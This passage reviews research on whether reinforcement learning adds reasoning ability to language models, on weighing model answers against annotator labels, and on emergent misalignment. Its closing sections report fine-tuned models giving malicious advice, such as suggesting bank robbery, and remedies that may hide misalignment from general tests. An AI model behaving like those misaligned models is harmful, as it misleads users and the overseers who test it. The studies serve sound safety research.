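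Their own results are a little less uniform. When they compared six RL algorithms after a short run, all six models scored slightly above the base model at pass@256 on the easier test, MATH500 (96.4% to 97.4%, against 96.2%), and three also beat it on the new Omni-MATH problems. These differences are too small to show new abilities, but they suggest that RL need not narrow a model's range, at least early on. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, reports the same crossover for Qwen3-14B, with a gain of 2.1 points at pass@1 and a fall from 66.7% to 63.3% at pass@64. On a 30-problem contest, that fall would be a single problem, so small declines on short tests need careful reading.

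Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning had a different effect. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions from its much stronger R1, and Yue and colleagues found that the resulting model scored well above the base model at every $k$ they tried. The model had learned methods from R1's solutions that the base model would hardly ever have sampled.

### ProRL

The main reply to this pessimism was ProRL (2025). According to *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL argues that base models catch up only in fields where they were already well trained, and that RL can greatly extend their reasoning elsewhere. ProRL trains for much longer than usual and includes measures to keep the model exploring. For example, it penalizes the model for straying from a reference model, but periodically resets that reference. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already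 learned from R1's solutions, rather than from a base model in the strict sense.

Wu and colleagues, including four ProRL authors, tested this by giving the models from before and after training up to several thousand attempts per question on mathematics, science, coding, factual questions and puzzles. The second ProRL model and its starting model both solved the same 2,388 questions. The ProRL model also solved 48 that its starting model never did, but failed 175 that its starting model had solved.

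Results on individual tasks support both sides. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first ProRL model was right 96% of the time on one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised accuracy on one attempt from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40% and the trained model only 30%. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring graphs with 20 vertices, the trained model stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL therefore extended what the model could solve in practice on some tasks, but its losses on others were larger.

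Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by SFT and by RL on the same collection of problems. On Minerva, the RL version scored 40.8% with one attempt and the SFT version 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the SFT version reached 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the RL version 55.2%. This is some evidence that SFT on examples beyond a model's usual behaviour can widen what it can do, even when RL gives better results on a single attempt.

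### Lucky guesses and chance

Pass@k counts a right answer however the model reached it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right one time in 1,000. The chance of at least one right answer is 23% with 256 blind guesses and over 99.9% with 8,192.

On AIME 2024, Wu and colleagues report 93.3% for ProRL's starting model and 83.3% for the first ProRL model at $k = 8{,}192$. Part of the starting model's lead at such a large $k$ could be luck. Models don't guess evenly among a thousand numbers, but a model with more varied wrong answers will hit more right ones by chance, and the same study found that RL made final answers much less varied.

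Yue and colleagues used far fewer attempts and checked some of the reasoning by hand. For 24 of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in less than 5% of attempts, at least one attempt reached the answer by valid reasoning. On AIME 2024, after they removed problems that the model could guess, the figure was 5 of 6, with one more too unclear to judge. Their coding results are also hard to attribute to luck, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests. Guessing therefore doesn't explain the main pattern at a few hundred attempts, although the hand checks cover very few problems.

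Chance also affects the counts of gained and lost problems. Suppose a model solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average, and training doesn't change that rate. The model has a 64% chance of solving the question at least once in 1,024 attempts. If we compare 1,024 attempts before training with 1,024 after, the question will look newly solved 23% of the time and newly lost another 23%. Some of ProRL's 48 gains and 175 losses must therefore be due to chance. But chance alone would make the two numbers roughly equal, so the surplus of losses is probably real.

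A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. Cai and colleagues calculate that after 256 straight failures, the true success rate could be as high as 1.16% per attempt, at the 95% confidence level.

### Format first, then some reasoning

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (September 2026), Du, Tang and colleagues examined models during training with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into separate features, many of which people can interpret. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, RL most strengthened the features that respond to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markup around formulas.

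The strict score counted a correct answer only if it was inside the tags that the training reward required, while the lenient score ignored the tags. A short run of RL raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Most of the strict-score gain came from the model learning to put answers it could already work out inside the tags. Adding the features that RL strengthened directly to the model before RL raised its strict score to 19.2%.

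For a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they collected 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when it always chose the most likely token but got right after RL. Before RL, the model solved an average of 23.5% of them in a single attempt, 91% within 16 attempts and all 29 within 64. This is clear evidence of amplification on these problems, but they were never very hard for the model. A model with a one in four chance of success per attempt would almost never fail 64 times in a row. The test provides little evidence about problems where the base model's success rate starts near zero.

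Longer training helped more. Du and colleagues trained the first model for 2,000 further steps without the usual decline in the learning rate, and its lenient score reached 40.8%, up from 30.0% before any RL. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. However, the score measures accuracy on single answers, and they don't report whether the model could have solved the extra problems before RL if given more attempts.

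In one comparison, a prompt with worked examples improved accuracy almost as much as RL on easy problems, but much less on harder ones. On GSM8K, the easier benchmark, the model scored 39.6% before RL, 74.8% with the prompt, and 76.0% after RL. On MATH-500, it scored 36.0% before RL, 45.2% with the prompt, and 61.4% after RL.

### Problems with no successes

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that RL mostly redistributes probability among solutions the model already samples, unless something outside the model helps it explore. Two 2026 studies gave models small amounts of this outside help.

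Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, built a toy task that makes clear what each model has practised. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. The other adds three to the first digit, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each problem requires two to four operations in sequence, including at least one of each kind. Qu trained three small models until each could do either operation on its own almost perfectly, then gave some of them 100 or 300 worked examples that combined the two. Qu then trained all of them with the same RL. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on 150 new problems, in per cent.

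| Worked examples combining the operations | Pass@1 before RL | After RL | Pass@64 before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 100 | 6.4 | 45.2 | 18.0 | 48.2 |
| 300 | 75.1 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 100.0 |

RL could improve this model only once it combined the two operations successfully at least occasionally, even though it already knew both. With 100 examples, RL then raised pass@64 as well as pass@1, so the trained model solved many problems that it had previously failed in all 64 attempts. Qu also describes earlier work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), in which models learned through RL to combine functions they had practised only separately.

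One of Qu's models, Gemma-3-1B, solved none of the 150 test problems before RL, but RL without any worked examples still raised its pass@1 to 47.6%. This is consistent with the rule because the training logs show that the model had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were enough for RL to build on.

Cai and colleagues tried a similar approach on real mathematics with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They ran three rounds, each with the same stages.

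1. Make 256 attempts at every training problem, three times over, to find those the model rarely or never solves.
2. Choose 20 to 43 problems near that limit, have a stronger model write structured solutions, and fine-tune on them.
3. Run ordinary RL on a range of problems that includes the hardest ones but still gives some successes.

Training with the teacher raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points across the models and three tests, whereas RL without the teacher lowered it by 0.5. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, pass@256 rose from 73.6% to 88.0% with the teacher and fell to 55.4% without it. Before training, there were 538 cases in which one of the five models failed a test problem in all 256 attempts. Training turned 226 of these into successes. Afterwards there were 350 such cases, so 38 were problems that the model had been able to solve before training.

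This is a substantial expansion, but RL may not have caused it. Cai and colleagues didn't test a model fine-tuned on the teacher's solutions alone, so we can't tell how much the RL stage contributed. Some of the starting scores are also suspiciously low. Their 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 in 256 attempts, while a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 83.3% in Wu and colleagues' tests. The test setup, perhaps a limit on answer length, may have held the larger model back. If so, it could already solve some of the "new" problems under better conditions.

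### A few decisive tokens

Earlier comparisons of token choices showed that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's predictions unchanged, but they didn't show whether the few changes determine the answer. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested this in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) by having Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions together with a version of the same model trained with RL. The base model wrote each solution, but where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the researchers used the RL model's choice.

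The RL model supplied only about 4% of the tokens in a mixture with the base model. On 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, the base model alone was right 10.0% of the time and the RL model alone 19.3%. The mixture was right 18.4% of the time, achieving 90.5% of the RL model's gain over the base model.

Part of the gain came from the first word. The RL model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%. The rest was harder to reproduce. Starting with "Alright" and then using the base model's own most likely token at the points of disagreement gave only 14.7%. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate the way the RL model pauses to check its work, cut accuracy to 4.5%. The benefit depended on choosing the right token in the right place, and most of the replacements in successful solutions were ordinary words rather than signs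 of reflection.

With 256 attempts, the base and RL models were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 61.4%, as Yue and colleagues would predict. The mixture solved 67.5% of the problems. Its lead over the RL model is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model narrowly misses significance. It therefore seems possible to keep most of RL's accuracy without its loss of variety. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created new solutions, because a finite number of attempts can't show everything a model might write. Their result does weaken one inference from pass@k, because a trained model's poor score at large $k$ can come from repeating itself, even if it has learned to make better choices at difficult points.

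### When does reliability become an ability?

Whether RL adds abilities depends on how many attempts the definition of ability allows. With no limit, RL can never add any, because a language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, as Wu and colleagues note. Even GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, has some chance of producing any proof. A useful definition therefore has to limit the number of attempts. A model that succeeds once in a million attempts has a 0.03% chance of solving the problem in 256. If training raised its success rate to 90%, saying that RL had merely amplified an existing ability would be misleading about what the model can do, even though the probability of success was already above zero.

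One success in 256 attempts may be enough for a person who can check answers with little effort, but someone who needs a single answer and can't check it benefits only from RL's improvement at pass@1.

RL could also let a model complete long tasks for the first time just by making each step more reliable. A model that gets each step right half the time completes a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model knows how to combine them. In Qu's experiment, the two Qwen models had mastered the steps but never combined them.

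RL is less promising for teaching facts. It could teach a model the birth year of someone it knows nothing about by rewarding a lucky guess, since only about a hundred years are plausible. But learning that year wouldn't help with the next unknown person, and the model would never guess a long, arbitrary answer, so there would be nothing to reward.

### The proofs of 2026

Results from small models on school and contest mathematics are a poor guide to what the strongest systems can do. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. Nobody had written those proofs before, so no model could have copied them from its pre-training data.

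The proofs show that whole systems can go well beyond what people had written down, but they don't show which stage of training made this possible. Such a system may combine pre-training, fine-tuning on worked solutions, RL, very long reasoning and a search over many attempts. With a reliable checker, a search that makes millions of attempts could prove a theorem using a model that succeeds once in a million. To credit RL, a researcher would have to give the base model the same search, checker and number of attempts, and see which theorems it still failed to prove.

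## Which to trust when the training answer and the model disagree

A proof checker can establish whether a proof is valid, but most training answers come with no such check. When an annotator's answer differs from the model's, the developer often has only the two answers to go on. A developer who follows the matching view would trust the model's answer, while one who follows the correcting view would trust the annotator's. Correcting the model without a way to verify the annotator's answer requires assuming that it is true.

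### Four cases

| Training answer | Model | Effect of matching | Effect of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Keeps the right answer | Keeps the right answer |
| Right | Wrong | Leaves the model's error in place | Teaches the right answer |
| Wrong | Right | Protects the right answer | Teaches an error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Leaves the model's error in place | Keeps the same error, or swaps it for another |

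Probes such as SliCK don't help distinguish these cases, because they treat the reference answer as correct. If the reference is wrong and the model gives the right answer 170 times out of 170, SliCK classes the fact as Unknown. Boundary training would then teach the model to answer "I don't know" to a question it had answered correctly every time.

For a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever the two disagree. Suppose the training answers are right with probability $a$ and the model with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. Then

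$$P(\text{training answer right} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{a(1-b)}{a(1-b) + (1-a)b},$$

which is above ½ exactly when $a$ is greater than $b$. With careful annotators ($a = 0.95$) and a mediocre model ($b = 0.7$), the training answer is right in 89% of disagreements. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$, it is right in only 27%. A developer should therefore side with whichever is more accurate on that kind of question, and the same model may be the better source on one subject and the worse on another.

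### Learning from a weaker teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied training answers with errors that the model could avoid. They wanted to know how people could eventually supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model to stand in for the people.

1. Fine-tune a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels.
2. Have it label new examples, and fine-tune a larger base model, the strong student, on its labels.
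3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{larger model with correct labels} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the larger model trained on correct labels 80%, the PGR is $12/20 = 0.6$. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0.

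Students from the GPT-4 family almost always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language-classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost nothing with the smallest supervisors but over 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On the task that matters most for training assistants, predicting which of several ChatGPT replies people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Burns and colleagues took this result as a sign that ordinary human feedback will work poorly for models that surpass people.

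They also tried a compromise between trusting the labels and trusting the model, adding a term to the loss that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students it was slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning, as one would expect, since favoring a model's predictions over the labels helps little when the model is hardly more accurate than they are.

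With unlimited data, a student would learn to copy its supervisor's errors too. Students copied some errors even within one pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping students at their best point recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap than training them to the end, but finding that point requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also concludes that the student shouldn't train too long on weak labels. Human errors may be easier to copy than a small model's, because a base model has read so much human writing.

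Results have improved a great deal on small models. In Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.78, settles each disagreement by Bayes' rule. In simplified form, suppose the strong model gives option A a probability of 80%, while the weak supervisor, which is right 70% of the time on such examples, chooses B. The probability that A is right is

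$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63,$$

so the model overrules the label. If the model had given A only 60%, the result would be 0.39 and the label would stand. This improves on a single rule for the whole dataset, but it needs a strong model with informative opinions. When the researchers tried the method on preference data with Claude Sonnet 4, it gained half a point, which is within the noise. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels.

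### Training without outside labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor altogether. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a base model finds coherent, then fine-tunes the model on them. For a set of examples $D$, with text $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the score to maximise is

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I(D).$$

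The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of these two terms. Without the penalty for contradictions, a search could score well by giving every example the same label.

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and have the base model label it, with the examples labelled so far in the prompt.
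3. If the new label contradicts an earlier one, try the consistent alternatives and keep the pair that scores best.
4. Accept the change if it raises the score. If it lowers the score, accept it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Repeat until the examples have labels, then fine-tune on them.

The tasks were to judge whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, whether answers to questions about common misconceptions were true (TruthfulQA), and which of two replies was more helpful and harmless (Alpaca), and to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 models trained or prompted with different labels.

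| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | The model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (one person's judgement) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

Human annotators got only about 60% of the blog posts right, so following their labels would have held the model back. Wen and colleagues also made labels that were as accurate as the model's own but whose errors were random, and these worked much worse as examples in a prompt. As in Ren and colleagues' experiment with self-aligning data, errors that fit a model's existing beliefs did less harm.

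They then used a version of ICM to train a reward model from 5,000 unlabelled comparisons, and used the reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production human labels. It scored better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model, so they aren't evidence that people would rate the two assistants equally.

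ICM can't find a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than chance.

#### Replications

Much simpler methods do nearly as well. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, found that putting randomly labelled examples in the prompt recovered 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a bare prompt and one with many correct examples. Evidently the examples helped mostly by showing what the task was. Reusing the model's predictions as new examples, while removing contradictions, recovered 83% to 100%.

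They couldn't reproduce ICM's results with the official code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%. They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA used the correct labels. For a question about Europe's largest non-capital city, the rule specified that London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg were either all right or all wrong. One obviously wrong answer could therefore reveal the labels of the others, so the 90.9% is probably too high.

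With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by roughly 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve. Shrivastava and colleagues think larger training runs teach the model something new, which training on its own labels can't do. They didn't run ICM at this size.

ICM has worked for other researchers. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei applied it to moral judgements with four base models. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked about as well as fine-tuning on human labels. ICM was weakest on utilitarian comparisons, where Llama 3.1 8B's score rose only from 52% to 60%. The reference answers in these tests are people's judgements, so a method that recovers common opinion will score well whether or not that opinion is right.

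### When the model and the annotators share a mistake

The model trained on text from before 2006 has to label three claims: Pluto is a planet, the solar system has nine planets, and Neptune is the outermost planet. The labels "true, true, false" and "false, false, true" are both consistent. But the first set is far more predictable to the model, so ICM would choose it, and fine-tuning on it would make the model more confident without giving it any new evidence. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that methods of this kind succeed when the model's prior is already a good approximation of the truth. The good results on TruthfulQA don't remove the concern, because its misconceptions are famous and a base model's training data probably includes corrections of them.

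Human labels can't correct a model's mistake if the annotators make the same one. Suppose annotators are right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the model is right on 80%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 8% of the questions. If the model errs only where people do, because it learned from human text, both are wrong on 20%. The label and the model agree on these questions, so a developer who reviews only disagreements will miss them.

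*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when something other than truth stands out in the data, using prompts and probes rather than ICM or fine-tuning. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy when a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. When judging whether political statements were true, nearly every method gave labels that followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. The methods were also about as confident about moral and political opinions as about arithmetic.

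In a comment on *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, the LessWrong summary of ICM, a researcher who mentored follow-up work on the method wrote that the most important test is on a model that knows what people want to hear but believes something else. With such a model, labels that follow human opinion could be as coherent as labels that follow the model's beliefs.

Finding a shared mistake takes evidence from outside both the model and the annotators. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes several ways to measure progress without ordinary labels, including running code, paying a greater expert to label a sample, and planting a flaw in an answer to see whether the model prefers the original. Planted flaws won't expose a shared misconception, since the person planting them has to recognise the error. An expert will expose it only if they don't share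 it. Running a test is better where possible, because a cake baked at 450°F burns even if the annotators believe it won't. Pluto's status depends on a definition, so the developer has to check it against the astronomers' 2006 ruling. In either case, the developer has to check a random sample of the answers on which the model and annotator agree.

### Wrong answers the model doesn't believe

Training on a wrong answer reinforces an error if the model already gives that answer. If the model has learned that the answer is wrong, training on it can change the model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

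Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on incorrect advice can also make a model broadly misaligned. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly incorrect or obviously incorrect answers. All of the incorrect sets and none of the correct ones caused misalignment. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested bank robbery to someone who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning that rewarded incorrect answers also misaligned OpenAI's o3-mini, although a reward carries much less information than a written answer.

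*Knowingly Wrong* measured whether the model believed its training answers, which these experiments didn't do. It trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. In every subject, the less the model believed the answers before training, the more misaligned it became. With mathematics, the share of misaligned replies to unrelated questions rose from 4% for the mildest errors to over 60% for the worst.

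Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found slightly more misalignment from subtle errors than from obvious ones. Their scoring may explain part of this, because it excluded absurd replies as incoherent, and models trained on obvious errors gave more of them. Another possible reason is that GPT-4o recognised the subtle errors too.

Very wrong answers differ from mildly wrong ones in more than plausibility, so a second experiment in *Knowingly Wrong* is more informative. For each of 12 facts that the model firmly believed, the researchers generated two sets of training answers asserting the same falsehood. The instructions for the first set were to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. The instructions for the second described a world in which it was true, and the consequences. The researchers removed the instructions before training. The first set caused more misalignment for 11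 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on that set, misalignment rose with how far a probe still scored the true statement above the false one. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions, excluding an outlier about Pluto. The two sets also differed in wording, which may explain some of the difference in misalignment.

Whether a trained model still "knows" that an answer is wrong depends on the test, as it does for ordinary facts. In the experiment with five levels of wrongness, the trained models' multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth, but the probe became less and less able to distinguish the trained kind of error from the truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also reports that emergent misalignment, unlike role-play, shifts a model's internal representation of truth. It is therefore incomplete to describe such a model as lying while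 its beliefs stay intact.

### Why the effect spreads

Wang and colleagues suggest that misalignment spreads because the model learns to play someone who gives bad advice, and that person behaves badly elsewhere too. They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in GPT-4o that responds to morally dubious characters, which they call a "toxic persona". It was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

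Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the base model's activations. The fine-tuned models tended to give more harmful replies to closer prompts, with an average rank correlation between distance and harm of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were only instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, cut misalignment by about half on average, though the content stayed the same. They also tested whether misalignment has a single internal direction. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code made misalignment worse in a model trained on bad medical advice.

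The distance result resembles the way new facts interfere with old ones about similar subjects, but it is a correlation, and open-ended questions tend to be closer to advice data anyway. The two accounts could also both be right. Adjusting the persona feature changed GPT-4o's behaviour directly, which is good evidence that the feature plays a part in that model, and distance from the training data could determine which prompts activate the feature.

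Ordinary data seem to limit the damage. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), only one of six small models became noticeably misaligned after training on harmful advice mixed with an equal amount of normal chat. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to reverse the effect of training on insecure code. But *Knowingly Wrong* cites evidence that both remedies can hide the problem from general tests while leaving it in place on prompts that resemble the harmful data. Filters are little help with plain false facts. In that study, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any dataset of false facts, compared with at least 76% of overtly harmful advice.

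This gives developers another reason to drop a wrong answer that the model already knows is wrong. It may also affect how they should teach a true correction, since the model can judge the correction only by its old belief. Answers that only assert Pluto's new status might leave the old belief in place, while documents that explain the 2006 decision and its consequences would give the model more reason to adopt the new one. None of these experiments trained a model on true corrections that it disbelieved, so whether such training causes misalignment is still unknown.
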